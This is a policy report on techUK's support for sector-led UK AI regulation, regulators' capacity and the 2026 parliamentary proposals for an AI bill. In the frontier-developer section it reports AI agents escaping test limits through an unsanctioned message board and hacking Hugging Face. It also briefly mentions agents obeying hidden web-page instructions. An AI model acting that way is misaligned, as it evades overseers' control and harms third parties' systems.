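# techUK on the Regulatory Innovation Office and UK regulators' capacity for AI

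## techUK and how the UK regulates AI

techUK is the trade association of the UK technology industry. In 2025 it had over 1,100 member companies, from start-ups to the largest multinationals, and in 2023 about two-thirds of its members were small or medium-sized firms. It puts their views to ministers, civil servants, regulators and Parliament. On artificial intelligence it has long supported sector-led regulation, under which existing regulators apply shared principles to AI, each within its own remit. (The label is a little loose, because some of these regulators, such as the data protection authority, work across all sectors.) The main alternative is a central AI regulator, meaning a single new body with legal powers over AI across the economy. The UK government chose the sector-led route in July 2022 and has kept to it through four changes of Prime Minister and one change of governing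 party.

### Whom techUK speaks for

techUK forms its positions through groups of member companies and through the responses it sends to government consultations. The pattern was visible in 2022. On the day the government published its first proposals for AI regulation, techUK posted a summary and a comment, and it invited members to a meeting two days later to discuss what the association should say in reply. It gathered members' views again after the white paper of 2023 and then submitted a formal response.

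techUK also works closely with the government whose policy it comments on. The government's press release launching the white paper quoted techUK, and the two had already worked together on a collection of AI assurance techniques, which are ways of checking that an AI system does what its supplier claims.

techUK's members have a direct commercial interest in how the UK regulates AI. They build, sell and use AI systems, so any new duty would fall largely on them. They want predictable rules and do not want to satisfy two regulators that ask for the same thing in different ways. They also gain from regulators that understand the technology, since a regulator without expertise can delay a good product as easily as it can approve a bad one. techUK may well be right about AI regulation, but its endorsement of an arrangement is weak evidence that the arrangement protects the public.

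techUK's members do not all want the same thing. A multinational that trains large AI models and a small firm that builds a product on one may disagree about who should pay when the product causes harm. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the companies that deploy their systems. techUK represents companies of both sizes, and its membership figures do not show whose view prevails when they disagree.

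### How the UK came to rely on existing regulators

The government set out its approach in a policy statement on 18 July 2022. It planned to give sector regulators a common set of principles to apply to AI in their own fields, rather than create a central AI regulator. As techUK's *Government proposals for UK AI regulation* (2022) explained, ministers wanted to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself, so they declined to fix a legal definition. They named two characteristics that make AI hard for existing law to handle, "adaptiveness" and "autonomy". Adaptiveness makes it difficult to explain a system's results, and autonomy makes it difficult to say who is responsible for its actions. Ministers left each regulator to write a more detailed definition for its own sector.

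techUK welcomed the statement. Earlier that year, in a paper called *Governance for an AI future*, it had asked for rules in proportion to risk that would not duplicate or contradict existing regulation, and it saw both requests reflected in the proposals. It also pressed the government to finish the white paper, on the ground that companies were already adapting to other countries' plans.

Ministers had promised that white paper by the end of 2022. It appeared on 29 March 2023 and reduced six draft principles to five, mainly by merging safety with technical security:

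- **Safety, security and robustness:** systems should work reliably and withstand attack.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out that a system is in use and how it reaches its results.
- **Fairness:** systems should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
- **Accountability and governance:** someone identifiable should answer for the system.
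- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a harmful result.

The principles had no statutory force. Regulators would apply them using their existing powers, and the government would legislate only after careful consideration and when parliamentary time allowed. techUK pointed out in *UK Government unveils its approach to regulating AI with White Paper* (2023) that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, came within the framework because they are autonomous and adaptable.

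Having many regulators and no lead body can easily leave gaps or produce conflicting advice. The government's answer was the central function, a unit inside government that would coordinate and support regulators without regulating firms itself. Its tasks included monitoring risks across the economy, looking for gaps between regulators' remits and helping regulators share what they learned. The white paper left open whether a government unit or an independent body should do this work in the long run.

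The government had planned to respond to its consultation within six months but took more than ten. In its response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the white paper's approach almost unchanged. It reported that it had set up the central function and had begun recruiting a team to assess risks across sectors. It announced new money for regulators' AI skills, issued guidance on the five principles and promised a steering committee of government and regulator representatives. It also asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. techUK's summary said regulators "will be required" to publish these plans, which was stronger than the department's wording. The government was relying mostly on requests because the principles were non-statutory.

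DSIT conceded that a framework organised around uses is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single use and may turn up in every sector at once. It set out a case for binding requirements on the small number of companies that develop the most capable models, while existing regulators would continue to govern how others use them. It wrote that every country would eventually need legislation, but that the UK would act only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

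### One tool, several regulators

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that estimates risk from a person's records, and a bank buys it to help decide who gets a loan. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how the bank treats its customers, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law on the use of applicants' records. If the tool turns down more applicants of one ethnic group without good reason, the Equality and Human Rights Commission may also take an interest.

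Now a hospital buys a version that picks out patients who need an urgent scan. The FCA has no role. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software intended for diagnosis as a medical device, and in England the Care Quality Commission inspects the hospital. The ICO is involved again because the records are still personal data. If both versions run on the same flawed model, the financial and medical regulators may discover the flaw separately, and neither has general authority over the company that trained the model.

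Computer Weekly reported after a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that at least 13 UK regulators have remits that touch on AI and that none is dedicated to it. These regulators enforce law that mostly predates modern AI. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that liability under existing legislation is the same whether an organisation uses AI or an older statistical method such as linear regression.

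The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which sits outside the central function, is a voluntary, non-statutory forum of four regulators: the FCA, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. In April 2024 it launched the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that gave innovators free informal advice on questions that crossed the regulators' remits.

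The government launched the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) in October 2024 to remove regulatory barriers to new technologies. The RIO has no power to overrule regulators.

The medical regulators in the example do not belong to the DRCF, so a firm selling to both banks and hospitals could take only part of its problem there.

### techUK's claim and its conditions

techUK has never supported the sector-led approach without qualification. When the white paper appeared, Sue Daley, then its director for technology and innovation, welcomed the plan and added that the government "must now prioritise building the necessary regulatory capacity, expertise, and coordination". The association's chief executive was more explicit in February 2024, in a comment published with techUK's *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI*. He wanted the government to deliver the extra funding for regulators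 and get the central function running. He also asked it to bring more expertise into government, identify the gaps in the regulatory system and assess the immediate risks. "If we achieve this", he went on, the white paper was well placed to give companies regulatory clarity.

Together, these statements amount to the claim that sector-led regulation works if regulators have enough capacity and something coordinates them. Capacity here covers money, staff, technical expertise and legal powers. If regulators lack capacity or nobody coordinates them, techUK's reasoning no longer shows that the present arrangement works. That would not mean the UK needs a central AI regulator, because the government could repair the existing system instead, as techUK has asked.

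The coordination condition is already in doubt. DSIT said in February 2024 that it had set up a central function, but in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that people harmed by AI may therefore have no means of redress. The following sections test the claim and each of its two conditions.

### The law in December 2026

The UK still has no AI act. Before winning the general election of July 2024, Labour pledged in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation on the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. That year's King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative programme, contained a more tentative version of the pledge. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

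techUK's bill-by-bill analysis, *The King's Speech* (2026), focused its discussion of regulation mainly on the Regulating for Growth Bill. The bill would strengthen the growth duty, which legally requires certain regulators to take economic growth into account. It would also allow regulatory sandboxes across the economy. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product under supervision for a limited time, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. techUK welcomed the sandbox powers but had questions about how the government would use them in practice.

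Responsibility for AI within government has since moved. Andy Burnham has replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister, and on 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Online safety and telecoms, two of Ofcom's main subjects, went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The published list of transfers does not mention the central function by name.

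Pressure for legislation grew in the autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Nine days later Narayan (2026), the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. He was less receptive in public, saying at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. A technology lawyer quoted by Breese thought this was an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material generally risks a civil lawsuit, not a ban.

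Ministers have turned to a bill already before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, health and water. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-driven cyber attacks and loss of control over AI systems. The government then tabled a new clause. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it in that form, the UK will have substantial powers over AI developers through a cyber security law, without having passed an AI bill.

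In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) set out ten remaining gaps in the safeguards around the most advanced models, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models for testing. The government has not changed its general approach in response. Its reply to the human rights committee, published on 20 November, emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators.

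Burnham most recently set out the government's policy on 30 November, before the Liaison Committee of Commons select committee chairs. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed an international agreement on AI safety during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The agreement would cover human control of AI systems, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for public benefit, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Asked about a domestic AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill. Companies that deploy AI in the UK remain subject to data protection, equality and consumer law and to the rules of their own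 sectors, which existing regulators still enforce.

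## Sector regulators or a new AI regulator

Arguments about whether the UK needs a new AI regulator tend to merge two questions. The first is who should regulate the uses of AI, such as deciding whether to refuse a bank loan or which hospital patient to scan first. The second is who should regulate the developers of the most capable models, before anyone puts those models to a particular use. The UK could leave uses to existing regulators and still create a frontier AI regulator, a new body with legal powers over only those developers. techUK argued mainly about uses, whereas much of the pressure for a new regulator in 2026 came from people worried about developers.

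### techUK's case for existing regulators

Katherine Holden, then techUK's head of data analytics, AI and digital ID, explained the association's reasoning to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October 2023. She gave evidence alongside Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, and Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The transcript is titled *Large language models* (2023).

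Lord Kamall asked the witnesses whether individual regulators would deal with generative AI better than a single statutory regulator. Holden thought they would, because they know the existing rules within their remits and how companies in their field use the technology, so they are well placed to see where the rules fall short. Ostmann also broadly welcomed the white paper, and pointed out that using a language model to write poetry carries different risks from using one to recommend medical treatment. A central AI regulator would need much of a medical regulator's knowledge to judge the treatment recommendation.

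After consulting techUK's members, Holden reported that many regulators already had enough legal powers to oversee large language models. Her main example was the ICO, which had recently issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot. She also valued the flexibility of the UK's approach. She said the UK could adapt as the technology changed, while generative AI had left the European Union rushing to update its draft AI Act.

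Holden's claim about powers is strongest for the regulators that techUK's members mostly deal with, which she listed as the FCA, the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom. She said the UK has more than 95 regulators and accepted that some had not yet considered what AI meant for their work. Ostmann said that only some regulators can write their own rules, some have little power to demand information, and some have to go to court to enforce anything. Birtwistle thought Holden's claim was true of perhaps five or six regulators, mostly digital ones, and that dozens of others lacked these powers.

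### What techUK wanted at the centre

techUK did not want regulators to work alone. Holden asked for a common framework for deciding which uses of AI are high-risk, because different definitions would cause considerable confusion. The supplier of a risk-scoring tool could otherwise face strict requirements when it sold to a bank and light ones when it sold the same software to an employer. She also wanted concrete guidance on how regulators should put the white paper's principles into practice. Her aim was to limit overlap and duplication and to stop problems falling between regulators.

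Holden was more cautious about giving regulators new powers. techUK first wanted an in-depth review of the risks of language models, probably carried out centrally, to establish which risks were new and whether existing regulation already dealt with them. She accepted that regulators might need more powers, but she did not want ministers to grant them in a "knee-jerk response".

techUK's members also wanted the central function to be "meaningfully independent of the political cycle" and of ministerial briefs, and to report almost directly to Parliament. Holden acknowledged that this would take more resources and parliamentary time, since the function would need a basis in statute. She thought it worth the cost because a general election was approaching and companies wanted a body that would carry on regardless of the result. Birtwistle saw few disadvantages. Ostmann added that regulators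 themselves had strongly favoured independence when the Turing Institute interviewed them.

The government instead put the central function inside a department, and Holden's concern now looks well founded. When ministers broke up that department, their published list of transfers did not name the function. A statutory body reporting to Parliament would have been much harder to overlook.

techUK's proposal was closer to a central AI regulator than the usual labels suggest. Its central function would have been independent, with a view across the whole economy and a say in how every regulator defined high risk. What it would have lacked is any power over companies. Much of the disagreement with those who want a central AI regulator is therefore about whether anyone at the centre should be able to compel a company to act.

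### Gaps that coordination cannot close

Birtwistle agreed with Holden that regulating AI close to where people use it has many advantages. But he said this works only if well-resourced regulators cover every area where AI matters, and his institute's research strongly indicated that the UK did not have them.

Some areas had no regulator. Birtwistle named recruitment and employment, and benefits and tax administration in central government. The ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can act on data protection and discrimination in hiring, but neither is responsible for overseeing recruitment as a whole. The gap already matters in employment. In its recent inquiry, the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Ministers could keep regulation sector-led and still fix this by giving an existing regulator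 the missing remit.

It is harder to deal with what Birtwistle called the upstream part of the supply chain, where a developer builds a model that many other companies use in their products. Many of the risks come from the developer's decisions, but the white paper was aimed mainly at those who use AI. Even a regulator that can reach the developer has limited power over how its model is used. Birtwistle's example was the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which could tell a developer that its model must not discriminate when it forms part of a medical device, but could not impose the same change for everyone else who uses the model.

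Ostmann described a similar limit in finance. The FCA supervises a defined set of firms, most of which use AI systems that other companies developed. A bank that runs its customer service on something like ChatGPT remains responsible for the results, but it may be unable to check how the developer built the model if no law requires disclosure. The CMA and the ICO can pursue developers in any sector, but only on issues within their remits, such as competition or data protection.

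Holden proposed that the central function look at the whole supply chain, work out where a problem lay and identify the responsible regulator. That would help if one of the regulators has the necessary power. Otherwise, the central function could only report the problem to ministers.

Some remedies would not require a new regulator. Ostmann suggested changing the law so that regulators could share the results of their investigations, which they found very difficult at the time. He also mentioned a proposal for a central register of models, with developers reporting on capabilities and incidents. Birtwistle wanted the voluntary commitments expected from that autumn's AI safety summit to be the basis for a legal framework. His institute took no position on whether a new body, the central function or existing regulators should do the upstream work. The upstream gap is a good reason to give someone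 power over developers, but it does not show that the UK needs a central AI regulator.

### A central body to promote growth

Matt Clifford made a different argument for centralisation in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which he wrote for the government in January 2025. He worried that regulators would be too cautious. He suggested that if they proved to lack the incentive to promote innovation, ministers should consider empowering a central body with a higher tolerance for risk. This body might license trials of AI products, overriding sector rules.

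Clifford's body would have more power over regulators than techUK's central function, but its purpose would be to get products to market, so his proposal doesn't support the case for a central AI regulator to protect the public. techUK's argument about expertise also applies to his proposal, because an office that sets aside a medical regulator's rule needs to understand why the rule exists.

Clifford has since taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic, which develops frontier models, and intends to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). The appointment came after the plan and does not make the plan's argument wrong.

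### The committees' proposals of 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026) is the clearest proposal for a central AI regulator. The committee wants a single independent body, set up by statute, to monitor AI harms and act as the central point of contact for anyone with a concern. It would also set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and punish wrongdoing. The committee also wants a bill that places duties on companies throughout the supply chain, with heavier duties for riskier systems. The bill would ban some uses and require advance approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights.

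It argues that someone who loses a job or a benefit may not know that AI was involved in the decision, and would have to work out which regulator, if any, could help. Existing law applies mostly once an organisation deploys a system, so responsibility falls on that organisation rather than on the designer. Regulators cannot test systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks.

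techUK's argument from expertise is a serious objection to part of this plan. If the new body had to approve high-risk systems itself, it would need to judge both medical software and credit scoring, probably by recruiting people from the regulators that already do so. The objection has little force against a single place to complain, since passing a complaint to the right regulator does not require deep knowledge of medicine or banking. The committee's proposal could be split along these lines, with a central body handling complaints, common codes and oversight while existing regulators kept the technical decisions.

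In a letter to the Prime Minister dated 17 November, rights groups asked for an AI bill and an independent oversight body with the power and resources to hold companies to account. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) reproduces the letter.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November focused on the safety and security of frontier models. Besides the lack of a power to obtain models for testing, it found that nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims and that developers have no general duty to report incidents. The UK also has no power to restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model. The committee called for an AI Safety Bill and a regulator able to halt models, which is closer to a frontier AI regulator than to a central one. It also suggested a possible statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

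The AI Security Institute is currently the main public body with expertise in these models, and it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee pointed out that this does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that a company will act when its safety assessment differs from the institute's.

Some developers accept the case for binding rules. OpenAI has backed UK requirements for the small number of organisations that build the most capable models, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). This does not commit the company to the committee's particular plan, but it weakens any suggestion that the whole industry opposes frontier regulation.

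### Personal AI agents as a test

Personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users as well as answer questions, are a good test of both sides' arguments. In 2023, Birtwistle warned the Lords about systems that turn text into action and about a new generation of AI personal assistants. Products such as Meta's Muse have now made such agents available to the public.

An AI agent might read a person's emails, compare insurance policies and buy one. The ICO has an interest in the emails, the FCA in the insurance and the CMA in whether the provider misled the customer about what the agent would do. No single sector regulator covers the whole transaction, but existing law applies to much of it. On 30 October the four DRCF regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how their rules apply to such agents.

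On 16 November they followed it with a joint letter to the Chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the Minister for AI. In the letter, the regulators updated ministers on their joint work and set out what they expect of firms bringing agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quoted their complaint that these firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

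Four existing regulators agreed a public position on a new product without waiting for an AI act or a new regulator, which is fairly good evidence for techUK's view on uses. The complaint about engagement also shows a weakness, because regulators would have less reason to ask firms to consult them before launch if they could require it. Parliament could make consultation a legal duty and leave the existing regulators to enforce it.

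Loosemore, who writes about digital government, pointed out that the four regulators are concerned mainly with consumers, but people will also use agents to deal with public services. An agent that makes a mistake in a benefit claim could do more damage than one that buys the wrong insurance. Loosemore knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on this. Birtwistle described the same gap in central government in 2023, and the DRCF cannot fill it by coordinating its four members more closely.

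The upstream problem is smaller for some agents than for a bank's chatbot. A company like Meta both develops AI models and offers an agent directly to the public, so regulators can act against it as a supplier, though only within their own remits. If a flaw in the underlying model led agents to obey hidden instructions on web pages, the ICO could pursue the misuse of personal data and the FCA could examine the effect on financial services. No regulator has a general power to keep the model off the market until the developer fixes it.

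### Whether the argument extends to frontier developers

techUK's case for sector regulators depends on context: they know the field in which a company uses AI. That reasoning does not carry over to a model that nobody has yet put to use. An incident in July 2026 shows the difference. Several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and they then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Onwurah asked ministers in her House of Commons letter what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Knowledge of banking or medicine would have been of little use in preventing the escape, which happened during a developer's own testing.

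The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's concerns about training and internal deployment also involve risks that can arise inside a developer before it sells anything to a regulated company. Judging these risks requires people who can test whether a model will evade its controls or carry out a cyber attack. The AI Security Institute has more of that expertise than any UK sector regulator.

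techUK argued that those who best understand the risk should regulate uses of AI. If the same principle applies to frontier developers, they should answer to the institute or to a new body that can draw on its staff. Holden's evidence is compatible with this. She suggested that the Frontier AI Taskforce, which grew into the institute, should help research the risks of language models before anyone decided on new powers. She neither proposed nor ruled out a frontier AI regulator. Her evidence gives techUK's view as of October 2023, three years before the committees reported, so it is not a response to their proposals.

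Holden also told the Lords that global standards were fundamental, a point that bears directly on developers. She repeated a comparison with climate change, where one country's efforts achieve little if another is free to undermine them. Ministers now rely on a version of that argument.

### The government's position in December 2026

Andy Burnham plans to put an international agreement before a domestic AI bill, with the G20 summit in November 2027 as the target date. On 30 November he accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner, Business Quarter reported. He also acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers are using in the meantime, does not fully address the wider problems of AI. In September a government spokesperson had said that the existing framework might not always be sufficient.

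The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was firmer on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, and he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He thought it would be as bad to have rules but no companies to regulate as to leave companies unregulated. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

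Reynolds also pointed to Britain's reliance on sector-based oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). Merging the two questions does harm here, because sector-based oversight is a reasonable answer to who should supervise a bank's use of AI but offers little to someone who wants a developer to prove that a model is safe before release.

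The argument about access is stronger. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself recognised. Constantin, citing the Guardian, noted that officials also fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if the UK created a new regulator. The UK might then have a legal right to inspect models but no access to them in practice. A power to halt a model would also do little if its weights were already public.

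But supporters of legislation worry about the same dependence. If developers can withdraw the institute's access when they dislike a policy, the UK cannot count on that access when it most needs it. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has called for testing before release to become the norm. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That would give the UK some leverage over foreign developers that want British customers, though it could not stop them from leaving. How developers treat European customers is a better guide to that risk than either side's predictions, because the European Union already has its own AI law.

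## Whether regulators have the money and expertise

Existing regulators will handle most uses of AI for the foreseeable future, whether or not Parliament creates a frontier AI regulator. techUK supports this, provided they have the capacity. It says some of the best-known regulators have that capacity and others do not. The government has so far provided much less money than techUK's 2023 evidence suggested was necessary.

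### What "tens of millions" meant

Katherine Holden told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023 that expertise and capacity varied among the more than 95 regulators in the UK. She said sector-led regulation would need additional funding, which she hoped to see in that autumn's Budget. She wanted every regulator to have a basic understanding of what AI meant for its work, but did not think they all needed the same expertise.

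Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute compared AI with industries that people need to be able to trust, such as aviation, medicines, food, rail and finance. He said the regulators of those industries receive "in the region of tens of millions of pounds per year". He thought this was the right comparison for AI, whether one body regulated it or many did. When a committee member asked for a figure, Holden replied that Birtwistle's seemed roughly right.

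Tens of millions is therefore a benchmark based on what an established regulator receives each year. Neither witness had costed the work or counted the staff it would take. It is also unclear whether Holden was endorsing the figure for the central function, which she had just been discussing, or for the whole system. Even if she meant only the central function, she was accepting a need for at least about £20 million a year.

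Regulators could meet some of the need by working more efficiently. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute warned the committee against having every regulator approach the same company with its own questions. An agreed way of collecting and sharing information would save effort, and so would independent certification of AI systems. Holden agreed with him about standards and auditing. But regulators would still need expertise to judge whether a certificate was worth relying on.

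### The regulators' plans of 2024

In February 2024 the government announced a £10 million fund to develop regulators' AI skills and pay for research and practical tools, according to UKTIN's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. On 30 April twelve regulators published the AI plans that ministers had requested. techUK called this a "litmus test" of whether the government could deliver the coordination and capabilities that industry had asked for.

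techUK found that the four DRCF members had produced the most comprehensive plans and had the resources and knowledge to carry them out. The energy regulator Ofgem offered only a light update, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards had not yet published anything. The plans from the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) showed a "desperate need for additional resources". The EHRC had said it lacked the capacity to meet the new demands on it.

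techUK thought the £10 million fund would help with discrete projects but did not raise overall funding across the regulatory system. The arithmetic supports this. Divided equally among the twelve regulators that published plans, the fund would have given each about £830,000, once. A regulator can commission a study or build a testing tool with that. It cannot safely hire permanent specialists without knowing who will pay them in later years.

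A published plan is only indirect evidence of a regulator's capacity, because a well-staffed policy team can write a good plan while the enforcement team struggles. Regulators also have a reason to exaggerate their shortages when the government asks what they need. But techUK's members generally want regulators to be quick and undemanding, so its conclusion that some regulators were badly under-resourced is stronger evidence than a complaint from the regulators alone.

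If more money was not immediately available, techUK wanted the government to help regulators share what they had. It suggested pooling experts, sharing computing capacity and giving regulators clearer strategic direction. A pool of experts could suit the EHRC well, because it may need a machine learning specialist for a few weeks to examine a recruitment tool but not have enough such work to employ one all year. The MHRA's position is harder because it deals with AI products continuously and needs people who understand both the software and the medicine.

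### The medicines regulator

The MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) reported that the agency had about three full-time-equivalent staff working on AI as a medical device and expected to have about 7.5 during the 2024–25 financial year. techUK thought this staffing level "highly unlikely to meet growing demand", given how many companies wanted to sell AI tools for health and care.

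Manufacturers must manage the risks of their devices, and separate conformity assessment bodies check the riskier ones before they go on sale, so three people did not have to examine every AI product themselves. The MHRA also had about 15 other people working on its own use of AI, according to techUK's *MHRA publishes its strategic approach to artificial intelligence* (2024). But that work takes different skills from regulating AI products. Someone who can build a tool to sort licence applications may not be able to tell whether a scan-reading system misses more cancers in some groups of patients than in others.

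The MHRA was also planning a change that would create more work. Many AI products were in the lowest risk class, which allowed manufacturers to sell them without an independent assessment, and the agency intended to move them into higher classes.

The MHRA said that £10 million it had received in the 2023 Budget was paying for two full-time-equivalent posts. techUK instead linked the expected rise in staff to the government's response on AI regulation, the source of a separate £10 million fund for regulators in general in 2024. The MHRA is the better authority on its own budget, so its planned growth should not be credited to the 2024 fund.

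The figure of 7.5 was a forecast for the year that ended in March 2025, so it does not show how many of those people the MHRA hired or how many it employs on this work now. Resources were still a concern in 2025, when the agency's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, told an industry conference how it planned to regulate with limited means. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, a membership body for people who work in regulation, reported the discussion in *MHRA's Tallon says agency wants risk-proportionate device, AI regulation*.

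The clearest later increase in funding is for the AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox for medical AI. In April 2026 the MHRA announced that the Department of Health and Social Care would give it £1.2 million a year for three years. This partly addresses techUK's complaint about discrete projects, because the agency can plan beyond one financial year. But the money is for testing new products with their developers, and most of the MHRA's responsibility is for products outside the sandbox.

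techUK returned to the subject in February 2026, when it answered the MHRA's call for evidence on regulating AI in healthcare. It wanted significant reform, including a fast track for low-risk tools and quicker approval of minor updates. Any streamlined framework, techUK wrote, would depend on the MHRA having "sufficient capability and clarity" to give consistent and timely guidance. Its members had also warned that reforms might fail unless the agency had the capacity to handle a coming influx of AI, according to techUK's summary. The response did not ask for a particular sum, a number of staff or a fee.

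This omission matters because techUK also wanted lighter checks on low-risk products before sale and more monitoring of how AI performs once hospitals are using it. That is a sensible way to regulate software that changes after approval, and a fast track would free some staff time. But monitoring never finishes, and the number of products to monitor grows each year. If ministers adopted the lighter checks immediately but funded the monitoring later, patients would have less protection in the meantime.

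The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body set up by the MHRA, made 44 recommendations in September 2026, and a central one was to monitor AI devices throughout their working lives. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reported that the government accepted all 44 on 6 October. The MHRA was to publish draft guidance by December on managing changes to AI devices, and a full implementation plan is due by spring 2027. The government will also explore letting promising tools into the NHS earlier, under safeguards, while developers collect more evidence. All of this will need skilled staff, so the spring plan should be judged partly on whether it includes staff numbers and a source of funding.

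### Closer contact with industry

By 2025 techUK was putting more emphasis on how regulators deal with companies. It recommended business engagement teams within regulators and more people with industry experience on their boards. In 2023 Holden had already suggested using secondments, placement schemes and advisory committees to bring scarce AI skills into the central function.

Regulators have good practical reasons to talk to companies early. Companies have much of the expertise in AI, and a regulator may learn about a new product before it causes trouble. A small firm that can ask a simple question may also avoid an expensive mistake.

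The objection is that such measures could bring regulators too close to the firms they oversee. Board members help set a regulator's priorities, and someone who has spent a career in the industry may share its view of which risks are exaggerated. A secondee who expects to return to a technology company has an even clearer conflict of interest. Engagement teams carry less risk, but they do not help a regulator inspect products or take companies to court. Moving enforcement staff into these teams would improve service to firms but weaken the supervision that protects the public.

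In her 2023 evidence, Holden wanted the central function to draw on a diverse pool of experts, including people who understood ethics and civil society as well as people who had built AI systems. Regulators' boards could likewise include patients or consumers, and could require members to step aside from decisions affecting a former employer. Regulators can also take outside advice without giving outsiders a vote. The MHRA already had an expert advisory group on software and AI in 2024.

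techUK does not lack access to the MHRA as things stand. It held a roundtable with the agency's officials while preparing its February response. In June 2026 techUK set out six points on which the National Commission's early findings matched its own positions, none of them about the MHRA's capacity. The match does not show that industry captured the process, since the Commission had 761 responses and many came from patients, clinicians and academics. It does suggest that, for this regulator at least, a shortage of contact with business is a less pressing problem than a shortage of specialist staff.

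### What the government has funded

Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended that the government fund regulators to expand their AI capabilities. Clifford and techUK agreed on this.

In September 2025 the technology department said regulators would receive £2.7 million to develop their capability, according to MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025). The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), published in January, listed a £3.6 million AI Capability Fund and an £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund, but did not explain how the £3.6 million related to the £10 million promised in 2024. The sums may overlap, so adding them could count the same money twice.

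The two funds listed in January total £12.5 million. Even if regulators received all of it in one year and spent it all on AI, they would share less than the "tens of millions" that Birtwistle said a single established regulator receives each year. The recommendation has been acted on, but the funds are too small to satisfy techUK's condition.

The government counted 38 of the Action Plan's 50 actions as complete after a year, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that it had completed only half of those on regulation. Hersey (2026) judged in *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard* that the government had made the least progress on the plan's regulatory aims.

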